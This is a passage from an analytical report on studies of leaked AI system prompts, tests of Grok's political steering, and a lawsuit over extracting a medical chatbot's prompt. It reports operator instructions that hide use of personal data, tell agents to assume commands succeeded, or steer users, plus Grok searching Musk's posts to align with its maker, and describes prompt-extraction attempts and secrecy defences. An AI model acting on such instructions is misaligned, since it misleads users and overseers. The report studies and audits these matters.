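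Only 74 of the 2,420 labels were problematic, or about two for each product that had any, and the other 97% were favourable. Nearly two in five products had at least one instruction that worked against users, but this figure treats a product with one bad line in a hundred the same as one whose prompt is mostly bad.

It also mixes very different faults. Problematic instructions were most common under user agency (18.2% of products), followed by truthfulness (14.8%). Lin and colleagues trace the agency figure largely to coding assistants and agents whose operators tell them to carry out planned actions without asking first. That can be dangerous, but many programmers choose such tools so that they don't have to approve every step. Under privacy, by contrast, one operator told its model to work users' personal information into answers "subtly" and never reveal that it was accessing the information.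 This is hidden steering in a much stronger sense, but it counts the same as telling a coding agent to proceed without asking.

Judging sentences one at a time can also hide the reason for them. Another problematic example is an instruction to assume that a command succeeded if the expected output doesn't appear. A prompt library's page, *Cline*, reproduces nearly the same sentence from the prompt of Cline, an open-source coding assistant. Cline's developers go on to explain that the user's terminal may be failing to send its output back, and they tell the model to ask the user for the output if it needs it. The instruction may still be unwise, and it conflicts with a rule elsewhere in the prompt never to assume success without the user's confirmation, but in context it looks like a workaround for a display fault.

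### The trend from 2024 to 2025

Prompts became longer and gained protective instructions. The average length grew from about 9,000 characters in 2024 to more than 30,000 by the end of 2025, while the average number of protective labels rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Lin and colleagues read this as growing attention to users. But length grew faster than the number of protective labels, so their density fell from about 1.7 per 1,000 characters to less than 1.3.

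The share of products with a problematic instruction peaked at 67% in the first quarter of 2025, fell to 19% in the third and rose to 29% in the fourth. The researchers left out 2026 because they had only four products from that year. The other 84 are spread over five periods, with about 17 in each, so two products can change a period's share by about 12 percentage points. The late rise could easily be chance. The earlier fall is larger, but each period contains different products, so a change in what volunteers chose to extract could have caused some of it.

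Successive versions of the same chatbot give a fairer comparison. Protective labels rose from 26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 25 for GPT-4o to 83 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and from 5 for Grok-1 to 21 for Grok 4.2. Claude and ChatGPT had almost no problematic labels throughout. Grok had four in its first version, six in its second, none in Grok 4, and two in Grok 4.2.

The zero for Grok 4 is surprising because an unofficial copy of its prompt from July 2025 told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Lin and colleagues may have had a different version, seen nothing wrong with that line, or put it among the borderline cases, which they left out of the counts.

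### Borderline and political instructions

The experts classified 29 passages from 15 products as risky but not clearly problematic. Some told the model to imitate a human or to dodge questions about what it was. Others encouraged emotional attachment, such as "Never end or suggest ending the conversation." A third group let users override the product's default behaviour, which gives them more control but may let them switch off safeguards.

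The remaining group includes the political cases, along with permissive rules on sexual and offensive content. One operator told its model to avoid "woke" answers. Another had its model promise a compelling argument "for or against any position on the political spectrum", even an extreme one. The second instruction could be even-handed in practice if the model argues equally well for every side. The first targets one side, so it is harder to see why it counts as only borderline under a dimension that includes neutrality.

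The line between borderline and problematic was also inconsistent elsewhere. An instruction that the model has "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" was borderline, while xAI's statement that there are no restrictions on fictional adult sexual content was problematic. An instruction never to end a conversation was borderline, but one to steer it somewhere new and never close it with an answer was problematic. Requiring unanimity makes such results likely, since one expert's doubt is enough to keep a passage out of the problematic group.

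Lin and colleagues don't report how many of these 15 products were also among the 34 with a problematic instruction, so the share of products with one or the other could be anywhere from 38.6% (if all 15 were) to 56% (if none were). Since the researchers left out the political passages, neither the main percentage nor the trend measures political steering.

### Problems with the counts and the ranking

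The paper's abstract and conclusion mention 3,249 instructions, but its body reports 2,420 labels from 1,818 passages. Lin and colleagues do not explain the difference. The larger number may date from before the reviewers rejected some of Claude's proposals, or from an earlier draft. The body's figures are the ones to use because the results are based on them.

The researchers also count successive versions of a product separately, so the appendix lists only 47 names for the 88 products. At least 18 of the 88 are versions of Claude, ChatGPT or Grok. An old version of Grok with six problematic labels therefore counts towards the 38.6%, even though xAI has long since replaced it.

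A more serious weakness is that the company ranking uses raw counts, which favour long prompts. Anthropic comes first, with an average of 62.3 protective labels and 0.1 problematic ones per product, ahead of Amazon (42.0 protective) and Cline (39.5). But the study's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has about 102,000 characters and 81 protective labels, or 0.8 per 1,000 characters, well below the average of nearly 1.3 at the end of 2025. Density isn't a fair measure either, since long tool descriptions lower it without making users any less safe. Still, a ranking that reverses when the measure changes is weak evidence of which company protects its users best.

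Overlapping dimensions inflate the counts too. Nearly a quarter of the passages have labels in two or more dimensions, most often unsafe requests and harm prevention together, so one sentence about dangerous content can count twice in an operator's favour. Short prompts have the opposite problem of too few labels. Venice, which sells a chatbot with few restrictions, averages two protective labels and three problematic ones, and is the only company whose problematic labels outnumber its protective ones. That may well be a fair assessment, but it is based on only about five labels per product. A product may also have a safeguard that its prompt doesn't mention, because the model may have learned the behaviour in training.

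Another possible source of bias is that Claude proposed the first labels. Its instructions named the company and product behind each prompt, including Anthropic's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) asked models to assign rival names to lists of good and bad words. Claude Sonnet 4 favoured its own name over GPT's in 97% of its answers. The study tested preferences between companies only with GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Anthropic in 91% of its answers when told it was ChatGPT, and in 8% when told it was a rival model.

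Judging an instruction is very different from sorting words. When Lehr and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini more realistic tasks, such as rating a job candidate who had praised one of the models, the bias was usually less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Telling the models to be neutral hardly reduced it. Nobody has shown that Claude Opus 4.6 favoured Anthropic in this audit, and a small bias wouldn't explain a lead of 20 labels over Amazon. Such a bias could matter more for Anthropic's near-perfect record on problematic instructions, where a handful of missing proposals would change the result.

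Human review reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators labelled excerpts from community discussions, either unaided or after seeing a model's suggestions. Those who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which shifted the overall distribution of labels. They also felt more confident but didn't work any faster. These annotators were crowdworkers, though, whereas Lin and colleagues used trained annotators and experts. Reviewers are probably better at rejecting a wrong suggestion than at noticing a sentence the model missed.

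The reported agreement between annotators, 0.933, is weaker evidence of reliable labelling than it looks, because it comes from a trial on only 20 passages and Lin and colleagues don't say whether they corrected it for chance. With 97% of the final labels protective, two people who labelled passages at random in those proportions would agree about 94% of the time on whether a passage was protective. A better check, which the researchers don't report, would be to hide the company names, have another company's model label a sample of the prompts, and see whether the ranking changed.

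### What 407 prompts are mostly about

*Configuration, Not Conscience* covers more text and makes fewer judgments about it. It merges four collections into 407 prompts from 62 companies and other vendors, about 370 of them unique. The merged collection includes 155 files for chat assistants, 108 for coding agents, and 99 that are either for narrow assistants or fragments, such as the extra instructions for a voice mode.

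The researchers sorted the paragraphs of all 407 files with the same keyword program that they used on the Claude prompts. These are the shares of all classified words:

| Subject | Share of words |
|---|---|
| Tools and procedures | 58.0% |
| Formatting and style | 12.4% |
| Memory and context | 7.4% |
| Safety policy | 5.4% |
| Identity and persona | 2.9% |
| Legal matters | 2.1% |
| Defence against hostile instructions in web pages and files | 0.2% |
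| Other | 11.7% |

In prompts for coding and autonomous agents, tools and procedures take up more than 80% of the words.

The program is crude. It sorted only 35 of 48 trial paragraphs correctly (73%), and it was among its least accurate on the subjects with the most text. Weighting each subject's accuracy by its share of the words lowers overall accuracy to about 65%, though six trial paragraphs per subject are too few for a precise estimate. The trial also doesn't show how many safety paragraphs the program put under other headings.

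Even so, the main result probably holds. If a third of the text counted as being about tools were really about safety, tools would still make up about 39% of the words and safety about 25%.

The researchers also counted 4,725 emphatic rules, which are lines with words such as "NEVER" or "IMPORTANT". Of these, 639 concerned the use of tools, about 11 times the 56 that concerned harmful content. There were also more rules about copyright (121) and about keeping the prompt secret or otherwise protecting the system (76) than about harmful content. The nine subjects the researchers list cover at most 2,434 of the rules, leaving nearly half unaccounted for.

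Emphasis isn't a good measure of how much an operator cares about an instruction. Operators are likely to use capitals where a model keeps getting something wrong, such as the format of a file edit. They may not need to emphasize refusing help with weapons, because companies already train models extensively to do so.

### Counts by company

The same researchers searched for words connected with harm, and their figures show how much the length of a prompt can distort a comparison. The last column here is worked out from the other two:

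| Company | Harm-related mentions | Mentions per 10,000 words | Approximate words in files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6,192 | 69.0 | 897,000 |
| OpenAI | 1,042 | 37.0 | 282,000 |
| xAI | 241 | 65.7 | 37,000 |

Anthropic's prompts contain 26 times as many mentions of harm as xAI's, but the difference falls to 5% after adjusting for length. Mistral has the highest rate (87.7), but that figure is based on only three files.

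Neither column shows who protects users better, because the search doesn't distinguish prohibitions from permissions. xAI's line allowing dark or violent sexual fiction could raise its score just as a ban would. The researchers recommend separating the two in future work, as AISPA's positive and negative labels do.

The table also shows that Anthropic and OpenAI account for 210 of the 407 files. If the rates are simple averages over all of a company's text, Anthropic alone wrote more than half of the roughly 1.66 million words. The finding that 58% of the words concern tools therefore largely reflects Claude, whose leaked files contain far more tool text than the prompts Anthropic publishes.

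### Configuration or values

The researchers conclude that leaked prompts are closer to configuration files than to statements of values. This usefully corrects the habit of treating every leak as an admission of something hidden. It is also right about what people usually get when they extract a prompt, which is mostly instructions about tools, files and formats.

Their argument is weaker as a guide to steering, and they raise the main objection themselves when they write that "a single sentence can carry decisive policy weight". WhatsApp's 12-word instruction not to recommend a regulator would make up 0.06% of a 20,000-word prompt.

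The researchers' own reading of the files also suggests that "configuration, not values" describes coding tools well but chatbots badly. Besides running the program, they classified each prompt's general stance as "operational", "caution" or "truth-seeking". Every coding agent, autonomous agent, app builder and search assistant was operational, but 152 of the 155 chat prompts were not. One person made these judgments, so the exact number means little, but the contrast is large. It matters because people ask chatbots about elections, health and their rights. In a search for legally sensitive terms, the researchers found 1,048 mentions of elections and politics, mainly in prompts from OpenAI and Anthropic. That was more than twice the number of mentions of privacy.

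Operators copy from each other's prompts, which makes it harder to infer their intent. The prompt for RooCode, an open-source offshoot of Cline, shares 54% of its five-word sequences with Cline's prompt, and a prompt for Tencent's CodeBuddy shares 50%. Tencent's sentence introducing the assistant is identical to Cline's apart from the name. An operator may have copied a questionable line without thinking about it. The operator is still responsible for the line, but it is weaker evidence of a plan than xAI's repeated edits to Grok's prompt.

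Neumann and colleagues had already studied 1,309 prompts from collections as they stood in July 2025. They read 41 line by line, then used a language model to find recurring ideas in the rest and grouped the results into seven topics: the AI's role, its capabilities, communication style, safety and compliance, technical operation, values and principles, and the quality of answers. All seven appear both in prompts for general products and in prompts for single-purpose chatbots, which make up 85% of the collection. A larger share of the text in the single-purpose prompts describes the role the AI should play.

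None of the seven topics covers the operator's own interests, so an instruction to favour the company's products or to keep customers away from a regulator would have to go under capabilities, compliance or style. A scheme built from what most prompts have in common tends to have no category for rare instructions, and such steering may be rare. Neumann and colleagues also warn that the amount of text on a topic doesn't show its importance, since a directive as short as "be harmless" can carry a strong intention.

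### Whose prompts never leak

The three studies are not fully independent, because all of them draw on CL4R1T4S, system_prompts_leaks and x1xhlol's collection. Neumann and colleagues used only collections with at least 5,000 stars on GitHub. If volunteers overlook a kind of product, it is likely to be missing from all three studies.

Volunteers extract prompts from products they use or that are in the news. AISPA's list has 37 chatbots and 25 coding assistants, but no chatbot from a bank, airline, insurer or government office. Companion apps, where emotional manipulation is an obvious concern, hardly appear. The larger collection has no prompts written mainly in a language other than English. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may over-represent products whose prompts are easy to extract or whose users are technically minded. In their abstract, they nevertheless apply the figure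 of roughly 40% to commercial AI products in general, although it comes from 34 of the 88 entries in their sample.

The missing prompts could be better or worse than the collected ones. A company with a careful security team may also have lawyers who remove embarrassing instructions, but a company with something to hide has more reason to block extraction. A small insurer's prompt may be missing because nobody tried to extract it.

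A sample of leaks can't show how well secrecy instructions work, either. In a subset covering all 62 vendors, *Configuration, Not Conscience* found that 35 had some defence against extraction or hostile instructions, mostly an order not to disclose the prompt. The paper warns against treating such orders as effective, since these prompts leaked anyway. But any prompt that such an order kept secret would be missing from the collection. Direct tests, such as the one in which 296 of 363 models revealed a protected code, are better evidence.

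Leaked prompts can also be incomplete, because volunteers rarely capture instructions that the model receives only alongside search results or a help page. Two of the clearest examples of steering against users or the law became public in other ways, WhatsApp's through a website bug and Alien Chat's through a criminal trial. Neither product is among AISPA's 88.

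## Re-running the prompts: tests of what instructions do to answers

Collections of leaked prompts show what operators write, but not how much the instructions affect a model's answers. A researcher can measure this by giving a model a known system prompt through its developer interface and seeing how its answers change. Grok suits this test unusually well because xAI published successive versions of Grok's instructions and sells developers access to the model.

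### How the test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the airline's voucher instruction really keeps passengers from hearing about refunds. She could proceed like this:

1. She picks one model and keeps its version and settings the same throughout.
2. She prepares two system prompts that are identical except for the voucher line.
3. She puts the same passenger questions to the model many times under each prompt, always in a new conversation.
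4. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer records whether it mentions a refund.
5. She compares the two rates.

If the chatbot mentions refunds in 46 of 50 answers without the instruction and in 5 of 50 with it, the instruction is almost certainly responsible, since nothing else changed. A single pair of answers would prove little, because the chatbot leaves out refunds in 4 of 50 answers even without the instruction.

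Any added text can shift answers a little, so a good test compares the instruction with a neutral passage of the same length. Comparing two versions of a prompt that differ in several lines shows only the combined effect of those lines. To find out which line matters, the researcher has to remove them one at a time, as xAI said it did after Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025.

### The New York Times tests of Grok

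The New York Times published the best-known analysis of this kind in September 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They did this through Grok's developer interface, with the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

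One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt from 6 July, which encouraged politically incorrect claims, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents".

By 11 July, xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, particularly those about government or the economy. The data blog FlowingData quotes the Times's finding that about a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

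heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* reports that Grok's answers had been growing more conservative since May, until an update just after the "MechaHitler" posts moved them sharply left. xAI reversed that shift within days. On 8 July Grok answered that there are "potentially infinite" genders, but by 11 July it was calling that idea "subjective fluff" and recognising only two. These reversals strengthen the case that the instructions were responsible, because a gradual change in something else would be unlikely to follow xAI's edits in both directions.

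The press accounts report which way the answers moved, but not how far, how the Times classified answers as left or right, or how many times it ran each question. According to heise, the newspaper asked its questions repeatedly, and the public radio station WUSF (2025) reports that the Times examined thousands of answers. If 2,000 of those were answers to the 41 questions, there would be about 49 per question, divided among all the prompts.

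"More than half" is also weak evidence, by itself, of an overall move to the right. Suppose 23 questions moved right and 14 moved left, which would fit the reported proportions. Tossing 37 coins would give at least 23 heads about 9% of the time. The division by subject is harder to explain by chance, as are reversals as complete as the one on gender.

The Times also put the questions to "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled ChatGPT's and Gemini's. Other studies have found that those two lean somewhat left, so "neutral" here may mean close to Grok's competitors. The Decoder concludes that the slant in the public Grok came from deliberate editorial choices. The comparison is good evidence that the instructions caused the slant, but not that xAI intended it. The wording of the edits and Musk's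 complaints are evidence of intent, although a third of the answers moved left, which Musk is very unlikely to have wanted.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the Times that Grok is "not that easy to control", as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025). Vague instructions may be part of the reason. An instruction to be politically incorrect doesn't specify a position on abortion, so how the model applies it to that topic depends on its training. Other lines in the same prompts may also have pushed the answers on social issues to the left, but the press accounts mention no test with individual lines removed.

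### What the test cannot hold fixed

A newspaper that re-runs old prompts needs to use one model for all of them if it wants to isolate the effect of the instructions, but it needs each prompt's original model if it wants to recreate what users saw at the time. xAI released Grok 4 in the middle of the period, so recreating the answers users got in May requires the model they were using then. The Decoder describes the tests as "effectively recreating older behaviors", but that would be true only if the reporters matched each prompt with its original model.

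The choice of model could greatly affect the answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared Grok 3, tested in February 2026, with Grok 4.3, tested in July, and found that their answers about abortion differed significantly. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions.

Search results are even harder to reproduce. The @grok account replied within live threads and could search X, whose contents change by the minute. A reporter who ran the early July prompt weeks later could not recreate the live threads in which Grok praised Hitler.

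The test also covers only the instructions the researcher has. Anyone who re-ran xAI's published prompt from the week of the antisemitic posts would have left out the retired lines that xAI blamed for the posts. Kröger and Barkett couldn't test the instruction behind the "white genocide" replies because xAI never released it.

The questions themselves affect the result. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) measured models' stances on international conflicts, using either questions built from a fixed template or questions written by a language model. Across 18 settings that were meant to be neutral, Grok 4.3's answers were 0.36 points from neutral with the templates and 0.05 with the generated questions. GPT-5.4 mini's answers were 0.48 and 0.07 points from neutral. In *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of 11 models, the language of the question was the largest systematic influence on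 how neutral the answers were.

A re-running test asks the same questions under both prompts, so the wording of the questions is unlikely to create an effect where none exists, but it can make an effect look larger or smaller. The Times used survey questions, which are phrased differently from most questions people ask on X.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinion first, which nobody could have predicted from its system prompt.

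Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its displayed reasoning included the statement that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". Grok then searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict, retrieved 19 posts and 10 web pages, and answered "Israel". The behaviour wasn't consistent, as another user who asked the same question got "Palestine" after Grok had searched for its own earlier statements.

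Willison doubted the obvious explanation, that Grok had a secret instruction to follow Musk. Grok's system prompt permitted it to repeat the prompt on request, and the text it gave him didn't mention Musk. Neither did the instructions for the search tool, which he extracted separately. On controversial questions, the prompt told Grok to search for sources representing all sides, which is close to the opposite of checking one person's posts. Nothing in the text Willison extracted supports eWeek's report that xAI had told Grok to give extra weight to Musk's posts.

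The prompt identified the model as Grok 4, built by xAI. Willison's best guess was that the model had also learned in training that Musk owns xAI, so when asked for an opinion it didn't have, it searched for Musk's as one that might count as its own. He tested a small part of this idea by changing "who do you support" to "who should one support". This time Grok ran five searches and gave a long answer instead of the single word requested, with a table comparing the two sides' arguments.

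xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, when it added its instruction about independent analysis. It said that the model, knowing it was made by xAI, searched for what the company or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company".

Willison had only a handful of conversations as evidence, and xAI gave no figures. A proper test would be to ask the question a hundred times with search on, with and without the words "built by xAI", and count the searches for Musk. Even that might be inconclusive, because the model may have learned who made it during training. Still, two explanations from separate sources agree, and the extracted text fits both.

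If they are right, the only part of the prompt that contributed to the behaviour was an ordinary statement of who made the product. A reader looking for political steering would have overlooked that statement, and re-running the prompt with search turned off would not have reproduced the behaviour.

### Personal details in the system prompt

Statements about the user can look just as harmless, whether they come from stored memories or an operator's description of its audience. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether such information has a different effect in the system prompt than in the user's message.

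The study used a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also used 50 labels for groups of people, such as "socialist", "union leader" or "Christian", based on the categories of personal data that European law specially protects. In the first experiment, each model wrote a 200-word description of each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, making 2,500 descriptions for each way of presenting the audience.

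A separate program scored how negative each description was. For each group described, the researchers subtracted the lowest score across the audiences from the highest. If a model's description of centrists scored highest, at 0.8, when written for nationalists and lowest, at 0.1, when written for centrists, the range would be 0.7. They called the average range over all 50 groups "bias". The table shows how much higher bias was when the audience appeared in the system prompt.

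| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The effect appeared in five of the six models, and it was stronger in the larger model of each family. For example, when the system prompt identified the user as a nationalist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction" to defend the nation's values. Claude wrote that centrists usually draw ideas from both liberals and conservatives when the same identity was given in the user's message instead.

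But the two conditions differed in wording as well as position. In the system prompt, the researchers also told the model to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. That instruction comes close to asking the model to adopt the audience's opinions, and it could explain much of the gap. To isolate the effect of position, they would have had to use exactly the same words in both places. The measure is also sensitive to extremes, since two unusual descriptions out of 50 determine each range.

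In the second experiment, the models ranked four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, such as organ transplants or disaster relief. The researchers compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) ÷ number of pairs

In the transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the four cases A, B, C, D when the user's message identified the user as Black. When the system prompt gave that information instead, the model ranked them A, C, B, D and wrote its answer in a crude imitation of Black American speech. Of the six pairs of cases, only B and C switched order, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67.

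System prompts moved rankings further from the models' usual order than user messages did when the identity was stated outright, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the identity was only hinted at through tastes and habits, the larger models deviated more if the hint came from the user, so the study doesn't establish a general rule that the system prompt makes bias worse. It shows that an operator can change how a model describes people, and sometimes whom it ranks first, with two sentences that mention no political aim.

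### Seven models and twelve political personas

A much larger experiment used openly political prompts. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3 and the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. They wrote 12 personas of 70 to 250 words, each telling the model what it believed. The personas covered the economic left, the economic right, social libertarianism and social authoritarianism, each at three levels of intensity. A thirteenth condition had no persona.

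Every model answered a 70-item political questionnaire ten times under each condition, choosing among five options ranging from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers converted the 63,700 answers (7 × 13 × 70 × 10) into scores from 0 to 100 on several political scales, then calculated how much of the variation in the scores was associated with the persona and how much with the model.

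| Source of variation | Economic scale | Society scale |
|---|---|---|
| Persona in the system prompt | 88.2% | 93.1% |
| Model | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Differences in how models respond to a persona | 8.4% | 5.1% |

The researchers concede that the large share is "partly by construction", since they chose personas ranging from a revolutionary leftist to a hardline authoritarian. The result therefore does not show that system prompts cause nine-tenths of the political differences between chatbots.

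Suppose, for example, that the models differ with a standard deviation of 5 points, while the personas shift them with a standard deviation of 30. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so the personas account for 900 ÷ (900 + 25), or 97%, of the variance. If the researchers had written milder personas with a standard deviation of 5, the share would drop to 50% with the same models. Bućan and colleagues cite an earlier study that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording. In that study, the choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variation.

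The researchers tested one model, DeepSeek, with a neutral persona of 228 words, about as long as the strongest political ones. It moved the scores by 3.9 points on average, compared with 37.8 points for the four extreme political personas, so nearly all of the movement came from the personas' content rather than their length. The political personas shifted every model's scores, although DeepSeek's moved about a quarter less than Kimi's and Qwen's.

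The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved the models 52 points from their starting position, compared with 38 for its left-wing counterpart, but this doesn't show that they are easier to push to the right. All of them except Grok started on the economic left and so had further to go. The left-wing persona brought them closer to its target (7.9 points away, against 11.5 for the right-wing one). The same problem affects the Times's results, because Grok had more room to move right on questions where it started out on the left.

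In a follow-up test, Bućan and colleagues used personas that specified only views on economics and government, but the answers on social issues moved too, usually in the direction that goes with those views in real politics. All seven models were worse at combining right-wing economics with progressive social views than with traditional ones. Grok's answers in July 2025 moved right on the economy and left on social issues, the combination the models were worse at, so xAI's edits evidently didn't work like an instruction to be a conservative.

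Each persona in the experiment replaced the model's ordinary instructions, whereas a political instruction in a real system prompt may be one sentence among thousands of words. The questionnaire also forced the model to pick an option, which ruled out the qualified answers chatbots normally give. The experiment shows how far an operator could move a model, but it doesn't measure what operators have done in practice.

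If an operator gives no political instructions, its users get the model's unsteered position, so Bućan and colleagues go too far when they write that this position "barely matters in deployment".

### Detecting steering without the prompt

All of these experiments require the text of the instructions, but Kröger and Barkett's adaptation of Prompt Detective, published in September 2025, requires only the product's answers, because it compares them with the same product's earlier answers.

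An auditor chooses a subject, such as religion, and asks a language model to write five open-ended questions that would reveal someone's outlook on it. She asks the product each question several times and saves the answers as a baseline. Later she asks the questions again and runs the test on the old and new answers.

The method worked about as well on OpenAI's models as on Claude. It detected 73 of 77 religious prompts and all 62 conspiracy prompts on each of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The perfect score with Grok 4's real prompt is weaker evidence, because all 37 detections concern the same edit. The researchers wrote only one altered version of that prompt, which had a conservative Christian outlook.

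The test's main weakness is that any kind of change can trigger it, even typing errors in a system prompt, as experiments with Prompt Detective showed. Kröger and Barkett suggest comparing the answers with the positions of political parties to see whether a change has a political direction, but they think existing tests of that sort are too expensive to run often and may miss subtle differences in emphasis. The method also needs a baseline from before the steering began, so it would never flag a product that its operator had slanted since launch.

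An alarm is most useful as a reason to look for the cause. If someone can extract the new prompt and has a copy of the old one, they can run both on the same model to see whether the difference reappears. If it doesn't, the change probably came from training, search or an instruction that the extraction missed.

### Auditing answers as well as instructions

Anna Neumann, Holli Sargeant and Jat Singh argued in Tech Policy Press in August 2026 for testing what AI systems produce, and warned regulators not to certify a system just because its prompt is well written. A company could write its instructions to satisfy the regulator while steering the model through further training.

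Neumann, Sargeant and Singh pointed out that instructions can seem clear but still be vague. For example, telling a model to be "truth-seeking" doesn't specify whether it should cite sources, state its uncertainty or present contested evidence. They want auditors to test products in different settings and languages, repeat the tests whenever the prompt changes, and check for needless refusals as well as unsafe answers.

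Nobody reading Grok's instructions would have foreseen its searches for Musk's posts or its leftward movement on social issues. Tests of chatbots' answers have also found other patterns that no leaked text would reveal. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), 7,434 people evaluated chatbots' answers to 200 prompts taken from Reddit users. Grok was the only model whose default answers didn't lean liberal overall, and its lean varied by issue. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed notably as politics in Washington shifted.

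Neither result shows why Grok differs from the others, because either instructions or training can produce the same answers. If its operator changed the prompt, outsiders who have the text can re-run it to test its effect. A dated text can also help establish responsibility, which is why Neumann, Sargeant and Singh want companies to document each version of a prompt, the reasons for changing it and who approved the change.

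Auditors can also use a leaked prompt to decide what to test. For example, an auditor who had read WhatsApp's hidden instruction about regulators would know to ask its support chatbot about deleting an account after losing a phone, and could count how many answers mentioned the right to complain.

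## OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical: whether extracting a prompt is lawful

Auditors often have to extract an operator's instructions to see them, and it is unclear how far US law allows this. In the best-known lawsuit on the question, OpenEvidence sued Pathway Medical on 26 February 2025 for trying to obtain its system prompt. Both companies make AI chatbots for doctors. OpenEvidence is based in Massachusetts, and Pathway was a less well-funded rival in Montreal. The case ended without a ruling on the main questions, but the two sides' court papers contain most of the arguments.

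### The chat of 9 November 2024

OpenEvidence let members of the public ask two questions a week and gave healthcare professionals unlimited use of a stronger model. To register, professionals had to enter a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleged that Louis Mullie, a co-founder of Pathway, registered in September 2024 with the NPI of a medical professional in Florida. It also alleged that on 9 November he sent the chatbot dozens of messages meant to make it reveal its instructions.

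Pathway did not deny that the conversation took place. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes a single 15-minute chat from an account in Mullie's real name. Mullie is a doctor in Canada and has no NPI. Pathway also accused OpenEvidence's technical lead of posing as a physician to try Pathway's product.

The most important disagreement was over whether Mullie obtained any of the prompt. Pathway said the chatbot kept answering with versions of "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence." OpenEvidence quoted Mullie's messages in its complaint but left out the replies, although its logs presumably contained both. It alleged that Pathway had obtained some or all of the prompt, but only "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet support with direct evidence. It also suggested that Pathway might have used other, disguised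 accounts. If the November chat had revealed the prompt, OpenEvidence would almost certainly have said so in the complaint.

### Computer access, contract and circumvention

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, applies to people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. OpenEvidence argued that the false NPI made Mullie's access unauthorised. Pathway replied that the act does not cover public websites. It relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 decision by a federal appeals court whose rulings do not bind courts in Massachusetts.

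Pathway added that Mullie could have typed the same messages without an account. That is hard to reconcile with the limits OpenEvidence described. At two questions a week, even two dozen messages would have taken 12 weeks, and a different model would have answered them. Pathway's better argument was that OpenEvidence had not shown that he obtained any information.

The companies also disagreed about harm. A private suit under the act usually requires at least $5,000 in losses, and OpenEvidence said it had spent well over that on investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway replied that only technical harm counts, such as a crash or corrupted files. The act defines loss to include the cost of responding to an offence, but the Supreme Court wrote in 2021 that the definition focuses on technological harms, so either side could have won this point.

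The contract claim was simpler. OpenEvidence's terms of use required accurate registration details and prohibited impersonation. Pathway argued that the terms were not an enforceable contract, because an unregistered visitor never has to accept them. But Mullie had registered, and OpenEvidence alleged that he agreed to the terms when he did. Pathway also argued that any breach had caused no harm, and a plaintiff in Massachusetts has to prove harm.

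It is less clear that extraction itself broke the terms. OpenEvidence said the terms prohibited extraction, but the clauses it quoted forbid getting around "any protective technological measure" and searching the service with automated tools. It is debatable whether a model's trained tendency to withhold its prompt is a technological measure.

The same question came up under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. OpenEvidence counted its NPI check, its passwords and the chatbot's built-in refusals as such measures. Pathway Medical cited a Massachusetts federal ruling that entering a valid username and password is not circumvention, even without permission to use them. It also argued that a failed attempt is not circumvention.

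OpenEvidence's fifth claim, unfair competition under Massachusetts law, depended largely on the trade-secret claim.

### Whether a system prompt can be a trade secret

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. To win a case, the owner must also prove misappropriation, for example that somebody acquired the secret by improper means. Improper means include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it.

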